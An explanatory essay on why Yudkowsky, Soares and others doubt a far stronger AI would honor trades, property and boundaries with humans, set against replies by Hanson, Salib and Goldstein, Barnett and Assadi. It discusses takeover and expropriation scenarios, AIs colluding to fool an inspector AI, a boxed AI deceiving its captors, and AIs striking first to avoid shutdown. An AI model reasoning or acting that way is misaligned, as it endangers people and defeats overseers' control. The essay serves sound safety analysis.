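# Why Yudkowsky, Soares and Allied Writers Doubt That a Far More Powerful AI Would Keep Trades, Property and Boundaries with Humans

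## The question: would rules between unequal parties hold?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than all of humanity at planning, science and strategy. Much of the worry about such an AI concerns what it would want, but an older and less familiar dispute is over whether it would keep rules with humans if it did not already care about them. The rules in dispute are those that let humans with very different aims live next to each other, such as respecting property, honoring contracts and leaving each other's bodies and affairs alone. Philosophers call these liberal norms, in a sense that has little to do with party politics. Among other things, they protect a person's boundaries, the limits of body, home and affairs that others may not cross without consent.

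Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a far more powerful AI would not keep trades, property and boundaries with humans. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Soares is its president. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and many of their arguments and those of allied writers first appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky started. Their skepticism applies only to norms across a very large power gap, meaning the difference between what AIs and humans can do to each other and without each other. It doesn't affect the case for property and contract among humans.

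### Hanson's retirement country

Human values are hard to write down, and humans disagree about them. Asking a machine only to follow the rule "Do not take what is not yours" looks like a much smaller demand. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known early case for this approach in his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*. He had just attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had overlooked the greater importance of law.

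Hanson asks what you would look for in a new country if you had to leave your own. He says you would want a place where your skills sell, good things are cheap and nobody robs or kills you. You would not seek out short, stupid, sickly people, or choose by what the locals tell survey-takers about their values. Hanson thinks the same reasoning applies to robots. While they are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because such robots make good partners. What the robots want hardly matters at this stage, so long as trade is their main way of getting it. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans have few skills left to sell, and their position is more like that of someone choosing a country to retire in, who needs the locals to respect their savings but not to want their labor.

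Hanson is hopeful about that later time only if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. If they do, human savings in a vast and rich economy should buy "a comfortable if not central place" to live. By this stage he no longer relies on trade to protect humans, and he does not argue that the robots would in fact share one law with them.

In a companion post on Overcoming Bias, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson attributes the preoccupation with robot values to an evolved fear of strangers, since our ancestors could keep peace only with people they knew. Humans have since developed trade, contract, law and treaties. These work between people who look, talk and act differently, as long as each party is similar enough to the other to use them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, take a similar approach, proposing that AIs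 be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue, to lower the risk of violent conflict with humans.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an early objection on LessWrong, argued that Hanson settles for too little. Trading with the world economy is good, but a world economy devoted to pleasing you would be far better. That seems right, but it concerns which future is best, while Hanson and MIRI disagree about which futures humans survive. A commenter under Hanson's own post addressed that disagreement more directly by asking what happens if the robots want to turn everything into paperclips. The paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is the standard example of an indifferent AI, one whose goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans.

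### The atoms sentence

Yudkowsky had written an answer before Hanson's post, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a draft chapter dated August 31 of that year. The chapter later appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), published by Oxford University Press. In the printed version, the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but "you are made out of ...". The draft has "does not hate you, nor does it love you", which means the same thing. Soares and others tend to repeat the draft's wording, usually with "made out of" shortened to "made of".

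On the surrounding page, Yudkowsky describes an AI that already has what he calls rapid infrastructure, a means of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. His example is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things out of individual molecules. He imagines a very fast mind developing it in about a week, starting by emailing DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. He writes that such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or "subtle economic coercion". It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and humans would die unless it considered what would happen to them when choosing the new arrangement.

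So the sentence presupposes an enormous power gap. How fast that gap would open is a separate question about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff was the main subject of the long blog debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues that MIRI published as a book in 2013. A slow takeoff would prolong the stage in which, according to Hanson, trade still protects people.

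The 2006 draft also contains two warnings about method. Yudkowsky urges readers not to start thinking up reasons why a powerful optimizer of no particular design would be friendly. He says biologists before the 1960s did this with natural selection. They expected it to do nice things, found elaborate reasons why it would, and were disappointed. He would presumably say the same of much of the liberal case. But he is equally critical of people who leap from what an AI could do to what it would do. One of his examples is the argument that an AI could wipe out humanity and is therefore too dangerous to build. That argument leaves out the AI's motive, and the skeptics' case needs one too.

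### Where the motive comes from

They take two premises from earlier work. One is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, as opposed to the rules it follows because they are useful to it.

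The other premise is that more resources help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued this in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. He lists the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and gives the example of a chess-playing robot. He says it will try to steal resources unless its designers are very careful, because the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. Bostrom includes this point in a broader "instrumental convergence" thesis that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

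Yudkowsky later gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list that included both premises and asked which items he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the item on orthogonality too full of jargon to judge. In the item on resources, Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost.

Both premises are weaker than they can sound. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people will build. On resources, Bostrom allows that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly drawn desires. He found that rationality biases them toward certain kinds of choices,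 but judged this weak support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The resources premise looks rather more secure for a single AI with no serious rival than for many AIs.

### Two claims that people run together

The skeptics' position contains two claims, and it helps a good deal to keep them apart.

- **(a)** Self-interest alone will not make a far stronger AI keep norms with humans.
- **(b)** Making an AI respect humans for its own sake, and not because it pays, is nearly as hard as aligning it fully, that is, giving it goals that humans could safely let it pursue without limit.

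Bostrom gives the clearest early statement of the worry behind (a). His example is an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi. People might arrange things so that cooperating with humans is its best way to get more digits, and it would cooperate for as long as that held. If it later expected more digits from destroying the human species, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Because the same goal would produce both behaviors, years of good conduct under the old conditions would have been weak evidence about its conduct under the new ones.

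The two premises do not establish claim (b), which also depends on a judgment about engineering. If almost any goal can go with high intelligence, then so can a goal of honoring contracts or leaving people alone. Bostrom says that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he thinks one that values only digits of pi is probably easier to build. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

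Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment in his June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", so the skeptics' verdict does not depend on demanding too much of AI. He does not ask for perfect values or for proof. He would accept a powerful AI that did one enormous, useful piece of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone at all survives. An AI that reliably respected human property and bodily safety would far exceed that standard. Hanson's seemingly modest request for law-abiding machines is therefore more ambitious than Yudkowsky's, at least if the AI must keep respecting liberal norms once it could profitably break them.

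The skeptics need both claims. If (a) is false, humans may be safe with an AI that cares nothing for them, for as long as the incentives last. If (a) is true but (b) is false, developers could still aim for something easier than full alignment, by building an AI that respects people's boundaries without giving it the rest of human values. Hanson disputes (a), as do those who argue that AIs would need secure property to deal with one another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano mainly dispute (b). An argument can succeed against one claim without refuting the other, and people in this debate often talk past each other because they haven't noticed which claim is under attack.

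### The dispute in one line

None of these writers uses the formula that follows. It is only a summary of what they disagree about. An AI seizes human resources when

V > T + C + S + K

with every term in units of whatever the AI wants, say paperclips:

- V is the value to the AI of what humans hold, including any gain from removing humans as a threat.
- T is the trade with humans that it would lose.
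- C is the cost of the conflict, including the risk of losing it.
- S is the damage to a property system on which the AI itself relies.
- K is how much it cares about humans.

The seizure is expropriation, the taking of property from its owners without their consent or fair payment. At worst it extends to their bodies.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, let V be 100 and let the AI be indifferent, so that K is 0. Early on, T is 60, C is 50 and S is 20. The AI would lose 130 by seizing and gain only 100, so it leaves humans alone. Later it can do nearly everything humans do for it, and humans can hardly resist, so T is 1, C is 2 and S is 5. The AI's deeper values haven't changed, but it would now lose only 8 by seizing to gain 100.

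The skeptics say that T, C and S all shrink toward zero as the power gap grows. S is the most contested, because its size depends on whether AIs could take humans' property without unsettling property among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think they could. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they point out that human societies have elaborate laws, yet those laws protect animals only as far as human values call for it. Hanson's retirement country example depends on S, since he concedes that T is small by then and retirees could not win a war.

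If the skeptics are right about all three, the rule reduces to V > K, and for an indifferent AI any positive V is enough. So it doesn't reassure them that human holdings would be worth very little to a mind that could mine the asteroids. But critics can reply that if V is tiny, a tiny K would outweigh it. The skeptics therefore have to argue that even slight concern of the right kind is very hard to instill, not just that AIs will probably not love us. Christiano disputes this part of (b).

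The formula assumes that an AI weighs respect for humans against what it would gain by crossing a boundary. An AI might instead refuse to cross the boundary whatever the gain, in which case K has no finite value. The formula also describes a single moment, so it leaves out that an AI that foresees T, C and S falling has a reason to behave well now and wait.

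## The skeptics' case: why trade and bargaining would not protect humans

### A gap in the shell

People who want AI to develop as fast as possible often say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answered them in a September 2024 Twitter thread, which MIRI reposted as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines the AI building a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches nearly all its light. Earth would go dark and freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

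Seen from the Sun, Earth takes up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI capturing the Sun's output would give up only that fraction of it by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault at $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it just because he can afford it. He might pay $77 for a cookie, but he would do so almost entirely because he wanted the cookie, and his wealth would explain very little. Random generosity wouldn't help either. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things to spend it on.

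The $77 figure is too low for a rigid shell. Because Earth moves, a fixed gap would have to run along its whole orbit, forming a thin ring that covers about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the shell's area. The same share of Arnault's fortune is closer to $7 million. A swarm of separately steered collectors could open a small gap that travels with Earth, though the AI would have to keep maintaining it. Both figures treat the Sun as a point of light, and the real gap would be larger. An owner who doesn't want what the money would buy would refuse at either price. The difference matters more to anyone hoping that an AI might care slightly about humans, because that slight care would have to outweigh the sunlight the AI gives up.

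Yudkowsky meant the example to refute only the inference from "space is big" to "so we are safe". It doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent to humans, or that humans would have nothing to sell it. He adds that the solar system's size does little to strengthen the hopeful case even if the AI does care. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people alive could supply that in a far smaller solar system. Soares points out that the asteroids don't help either, since an indifferent AI can mine them and harvest Earth too.

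These arguments assume an AI that still wants more energy after its first few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's simplest argument for this assumption is commercial. A company whose AI went off into the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another, and if that company stopped, its competitors would continue. He also argues that an AI with many goals would keep wanting more energy if more energy could always advance even one of them a little further, and that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its work. His example was a 2024 OpenAI model that found an unplanned way to finish a hacking exercise after the exercise had broken.

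That case is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that it produces a limitless appetite for resources, since a system can persist at its current task and want nothing afterwards. The commercial argument seems stronger to me than the test case alone would suggest, but it supports only the claim that *some* AI will want more. Whether that AI could take what it wanted depends on the other AIs.

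### Hotdogs, buns and horses

Yudkowsky compares the idea that humans could pay for their sunlight to a plan to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault would value the cookie at more than $77, he won't pay that much while he can get one for less elsewhere.

The standard reply is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the result and illustrates it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both.

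| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Labor for 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Labor for 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total labor without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Production with trade | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 45 hotdogs, no buns |
| Total labor with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, or two buns per hotdog, and each country ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Both gain because a hotdog takes as much labor as 2.25 buns in Freedonia but only as much as 1.5 buns in Sylvania. At any exchange rate between those two, Freedonia does better to buy hotdogs and Sylvania does better to sell them. This would hold even if Freedonia were a thousand times faster at both tasks, as long as the two countries' labor ratios still differed.

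But Freedonia gains only one hour in 26 from the trade. In the rule V > T + C + S + K, that hour is T, the trade it would lose by seizing Sylvania. The example contains no V, because it assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's argument, states what the example leaves out: you don't have to compensate people if you can force them to produce what you want or simply take their resources.

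The number of working horses in Britain fell even though their labor was still worth something. There were 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer paid for its feed. Ricardo's result guarantees gains from trade, but the weaker party's share may be too small to keep it alive.

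Unlike horses, people can own land or shares, and they could live off them after their wages collapsed, as Hanson's retirees do. What happened to horses is therefore evidence against relying on human labor for protection, but it leaves open whether an AI would respect human savings.

Economists have a better version of the trade argument, based on the scarcity of computing power. In an example from Econlib, an economics website, an AI might be better than a radiologist at every part of the job, but the computing power it would use on the parts that need human judgment could diagnose thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave those parts to the human. Econlib also warns that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, and that very cheap computing could threaten the floor under human wages.

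The radiologist's position is safe only while the AI can't turn the food, land and energy that support the radiologist into more computing power. Once it can, it will compare the radiologist with whatever it could run on the same resources. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could use $77 of sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could make with it.

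Soares went further in 2023, arguing that a capable enough AI could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner than you. He answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by saying that humans don't yet know how to reassemble a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. If they learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may fall as the number of horses did. The remaining horses survive largely because some people like having them around, and Soares thinks humans would need an AI to want them around in a similar way.

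Risk might still hold the AI back, since it could lose the trade if it tried to seize the human's resources and failed. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* tests this with a human who can make a hundred cat videos a day for an AI that wants them. Even if the universe lasted only for that day, the AI would try to take the human's resources with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. This implies that the resources are worth roughly fifty thousand times as much to the AI as the trade. A longer future or a more efficient AI would justify even worse odds. But the calculation leaves out punishment, and an AI that expected humans or other AIs to destroy it after a failed attempt would need much better odds. The post also accepts that comparative advantage works for people who are already protected in some other way.

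### How the 2025 book puts it

According to its online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the 2025 book discusses trading partners and the "big universe" objection in that chapter. The online answers rely more on efficiency than on Ricardo. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. They say a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors working with an AI often diagnose worse than the AI by itself. They add that a superintelligence that wanted a range of perspectives could design many minds that varied more than humans do and used less energy.

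The same answer claims that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than in which it builds a flourishing human civilization. Counting scenarios is a weak argument by itself, because people are choosing what to train AIs for and the scenarios are not equally likely. The efficiency argument assumes only that an AI values humans for their output and can get that output more efficiently some other way, so it doesn't depend on the count.

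Soares also gives the AI a motive unrelated to how useful humans are. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival even if its makers were not. He thinks dismantling humanity would probably be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from whatever humans built next. This motive adds to V in the rule above, so V could be large even if human property were worth almost nothing.

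This motive supports disarming humans more clearly than it supports killing them. An AI could seize the chip factories and monitor the laboratories while letting people live under close supervision. That would still violate liberal norms on a huge scale. An indifferent AI would choose between supervision and extermination solely by which took fewer resources, and that depends on how hard humans are to supervise.

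### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky rejects the hope that humans could join agreements among several superintelligences or play them off against each other. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the twenty would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humans, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

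The argument depends on legibility, meaning whether one agent can inspect another's mind well enough to know if it will keep a promise. Suppose each AI promises never to use a devastating weapon against any agent that can read its code, confirm the promise and prove that it has made the same one. Humans can't read the code or prove their own promise, so the pact protects only the AIs. If Anyone Builds It adds that AIs that can't yet read each other might redesign themselves so that they can, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Humans couldn't safely take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

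Point 35 applies this to a safety plan in which one AI checks another's work. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs molecular machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the designs. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that lets its designs through. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that kills everyone, even if the two never discuss it. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

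In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) doubts that collusion would be so general. He suggests that aligning AIs may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that alignment need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. An inspector that cared even moderately about its job could report the offer. Point 35 also requires AIs to read each other far better than humans can read either of them. That is plausible for mature superintelligences but much less so for early systems, which may understand each other's workings little better than their makers do.

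### An AI that promises half the universe

Soares argued in 2022 against another hope some people hold, that a paperclip maximizer might leave humans a few stars if it followed logical decision theory (LDT). LDT is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, including where others predict that output. LDT agents can cooperate in situations where more conventional agents betray each other, but Soares thinks people who draw hope from this misunderstand why LDT agents cooperate.

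He starts from Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in another only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. An LDT agent takes just the million-dollar box, because the predictor's action depends on what the agent's procedure would choose. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better once p exceeds 50.05%. But if the predictor fills the boxes without regard to the agent's choice, an LDT agent takes both. It cooperates only where the other side's choice depends on its own, and only because it gets more of what it wants that way.

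Now suppose humans have a paperclip maximizer locked in a box, and it promises them half the universe if they let it out. Soares thinks it would really just hack its way past them, but he grants for the sake of argument that it can't. Let *h* be the chance that humans release it if it is the kind of AI that keeps the promise, and *d* the chance that they release it if it is the kind that breaks it. Count the whole universe as 1 and staying in the box as 0. Keeping the promise is then worth *h*/2 to the AI, and breaking it is worth *d*. Honesty pays only if

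h > 2d

so humans must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. If they release honest AIs 60% of the time and dishonest ones 20% of the time, honesty is worth 0.30 and betrayal 0.20. If they can't tell the difference and release either kind half the time, honesty is worth 0.25 and betrayal 0.50.

The second case is the one Soares worries about. People might look at the code, give the AI a 50% chance of keeping its word, and calculate that they can expect a quarter of the universe. That could seem better than waiting for a competitor to release something worse. But by the same reasoning they would also release an AI that looked identical but would break its word, so the AI gains nothing by being honest.

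An honest AI would have a reason to make itself legible, but Soares replies that a dishonest one has an even stronger reason to *look* legible. It could hide a small password in a part of its code that humans don't understand, and cooperate only with agents able to find it. An alien superintelligence would find the password and get the AI's cooperation, but the AI would betray humans, who would see a mostly understandable program with a few obscure parts.

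If humans ask for only a tiny share *s* of the universe, even a slight ability to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones would be enough, because an AI gains from honesty when (1 − s)h > d. A single star system is only about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. Soares answers that the AI can decide whether to keep the deal long after its release, when it can study what its captors looked at. If they were looking in the wrong place, he thinks it could become more than 10²⁴ to 1 confident that their decision hadn't depended on its honesty, which takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses.

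This is the least secure part of his argument. Such high confidence has to allow for mistakes about both the decision theory and the humans, and he admits that smaller prizes are easier to get and that his numbers might be wrong. He also leaves open the possibility that the AI might store scans of human brains in case aliens will pay for them, though he says humans would then owe their survival to the aliens' kindness.

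He thinks threats do no better. People might plan to run many copies of the AI later and punish them if the original had betrayed its makers. An LDT agent would generally refuse to give in, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. Rewards would be too small. Suppose humans promise to use their half of the universe to simulate the AI's situation many times, so that it can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and to give it another 1% for behaving well. The AI would then get at most 51% of the universe by cooperating, compared with all of it by betraying them.

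Humans would also have to say what they wanted their half used for. They would have to check that a phrase such as "make things good" corresponded to the right concept in the AI's own thinking, and that the promise bound the whole mind. Soares regards this as a large part of the alignment problem. He concludes that anyone who could verify such a bargain could probably build an aligned AI instead, since it should be easier to confirm that a mind will help unconditionally than that it will help because of a complicated deal.

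## The reply that AIs would need secure property themselves

Critics of claim (a) think the skeptics underestimate how much even an indifferent AI would lose by robbing humans, through lost trade (T), conflict (C) or damage to the property system that protects its own wealth (S).

### From a prisoner's dilemma to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. The developer may switch it off or retrain it, and has good reason to do so if the AI's goals are even partly wrong. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, and an AI attack includes anything that permanently stops humans from obstructing it.

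| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

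Giving AIs only a right not to be switched off doesn't reliably help either. Suppose humans respect that right but make the AI work for them. Humans must leave the AI more than 1,000, or it will do better by attacking, and they must keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better to leave it alone. With 5,000 to divide, they can do both. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, there wouldn't be enough for both, though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans might also withdraw the right later, and the AI would know that.

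Contracts change each side's incentives because both sides gain from them. A court can enforce the sale of a vaccine formula for some computing time, but it couldn't enforce an agreement not to wipe each other out, because the winner would have no court left to face. In the model, each sale is worth 3 to each side, and the sales continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

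Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more sales were needed. That holds only if the discount is tiny. If every sale has a chance q of being the last, trade is worth 3/q on average, which exceeds 5,000 only when q is below 0.06%. An AI that expected a thousand more sales would do better to attack now. If both sides knew which sale would be the last, each would want to attack just before it, so the model needs trade with no fixed end. Even then, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to trade. The law is partly there to convince each side that the other means to trade.

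All of this depends on AIs still wanting human labor. Humans could sell land or chips instead, but only until they ran out. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable long after AIs are better at everything, but they say this depends on which resources AIs are short of. An AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, since human workers don't need chips to run, but an AI short of energy would want the energy that keeps people alive.

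They intend the proposal for AIs of moderate power. They accept that legal rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with trivial losses and had no use for human work. They also accept that rights might help a moderately powerful AI become one like that, so they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. The skeptics can accept nearly all of this, because claim (a) is about an AI that no longer needs to trade.

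### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes a related case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines a paperclip maximizer with roughly human abilities. If humans catch it stealing, they will lock it up or switch it off, and it will make no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property, it can instead earn money and buy paperclips openly. Barnett accepts that an AI that valued stealing for its own sake would still steal, but he thinks such goals are rare.

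A commenter replied that an AI can own property and also break the law. Owning property can get an AI more paperclips, and secretly starting a pandemic as well may get it more still, since AIs don't fall ill. In the commenter's example, humans are mismanaging their part of a contract, and the AI would double its wealth if they died. If there is a 40% chance that it is caught and loses everything, it still expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. Barnett's comparison between an honest AI and a thief leaves out an AI that is mostly honest but steals when it expects to gain.

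Barnett also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational agents go to war only when bargaining fails, since war destroys things they could have divided. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%.

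The same calculation leaves humans with much less when the AI is far more powerful. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it expects about 98% from fighting. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it would leave humans with less than 2%. On Fearon's argument, an AI has a reason to avoid war but no reason to leave humans what they now own. The commenter adds that such a deal would be extortion, and that an AI could ask for more five minutes later.

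### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that even humans who do no work and live off land and shares, like Hanson's retirees, would be protected if many different AIs also owned property. If some AIs robbed the humans, every other owner would worry about being next, and owners who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. The robbers would then have less to buy, and their own wealth would be less safe.

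Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that they know total expropriation would damage trust in property everywhere. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops. In AXRP's February 2026 interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was also under way, so the seizures can't account for all of the decline.

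Some invented numbers show how much fear it would take. Suppose humans hold 1% of all wealth, AIs hold the other 99%, and the AIs can seize the human part for free and share it out in proportion. An AI with 99 units would then have 100. Let p be the amount by which the seizure raises that AI's own risk of losing everything. If the AI cares only about its average result, the seizure pays when

100(1 − p) > 99

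so p has to be less than one percentage point. That is a low bar for Assadi's argument to clear, and the poorer humans are, the lower it gets. If they held 20% of wealth, the AIs could accept up to 20 points of added risk. The limit also covers the AI's whole future. For an AI that cares what it will own in a thousand years, an added risk of about one in 100,000 per year would be enough to reach it.

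Theft is much more attractive to an AI that doesn't share what it takes. An AI with 1% of the world's wealth that took all human property would double its holdings, and it would come out ahead on average unless the theft carried at least a 50% chance of losing everything. Other AIs would have to stop it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, worries that each AI might have roughly a 0.5% chance of trying, and that one successful theft would weaken everyone else's reasons to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, and says that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

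Filan's main objection is that property rights are useful because they get productive agents to produce. Alaskans work, and so did the Russian peasants. If humans produced nothing, AIs could deny them property rights without losing any output. Assadi replies that most AIs will themselves be obsolete one day. A weaker AI that has saved up property will not want a rule under which agents lose their property once they stop being useful. Even the strongest AIs, which lack this fear, might not want to provoke a strike by the weaker AIs that work for them.

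Filan points out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors have never been able to do. Assadi answers that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own hardware. He adds that small, cheap AIs may always be best for some jobs, so the victors would just have to build them again. Neither claims to know how easy it will be to protect a data center from the AIs running in it.

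### Rules that leave humans out

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail under some other arrangements, such as a rule that protects AIs and nobody else. He answers that most possible divisions between groups never lead to war, and he sees no reason for AIs to unite against humans instead of forming mixed coalitions. In his view, denying AIs rights is what would make the division between humans and AIs matter. Slave revolts, for example, have often ended in the massacre of free people in general, as in Haiti in 1804.

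That explains why AIs might not start a fight, but it gives little reason to think that S, the damage to their own property system, would be large. A sharp line between AIs and humans would reassure AIs that own property. Human law already excludes animals, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, and farmers don't expect to lose their farms because they send pigs to slaughter. p could be close to zero if other AIs concluded from the robbery that AIs rob humans, but it could easily be more than one point if they concluded that the strong rob the useless. Assadi gives good reasons for some AIs to fear the second lesson, but AIs that wanted the human property would have strong reason to promote the first.

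Another exception is a society of AIs that coordinate so well that they don't need property rights, or need them only among themselves. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of superintelligences that read each other's code. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate this well. Even fully rational agents fail to reach deals when they have private information or can't bind their future selves, and neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs might jointly build what he calls a treaty bot, an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly.

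Skeptics often compare humans in such a world to ants, with which nobody trades. Assadi borrows his answer from Katja Grace's essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*. Grace argues that ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and that people don't hire them mainly because they can't explain the job to ants, whereas humans can talk to AIs. Assadi adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach understands very little of how Amazon organizes itself, yet Amazon leaves his property alone.

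Filan points out in the interview that humans kill pigs, even though pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and don't worry that AIs might one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replies that animals don't keep to a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will certainly know that stronger ones are coming. That is a reasonable answer, but the ice cream seller is a weaker example, because a government more powerful than Amazon would punish it for robbing him. Humans dealing with superintelligences might have no such government to protect them.

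### Conquerors who left something

Assadi also uses history to argue that strong groups rarely take everything from weak ones. Under British rule, some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In the interview, he adds that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He also says that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser persuaded them to tax the people instead.

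These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. The Chinese could pay taxes, and Assadi himself says that keeping the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to run. The cases are decent evidence for Salib and Goldstein's argument, which relies on humans being useful, but weaker evidence for an argument meant to protect people who have nothing to offer.

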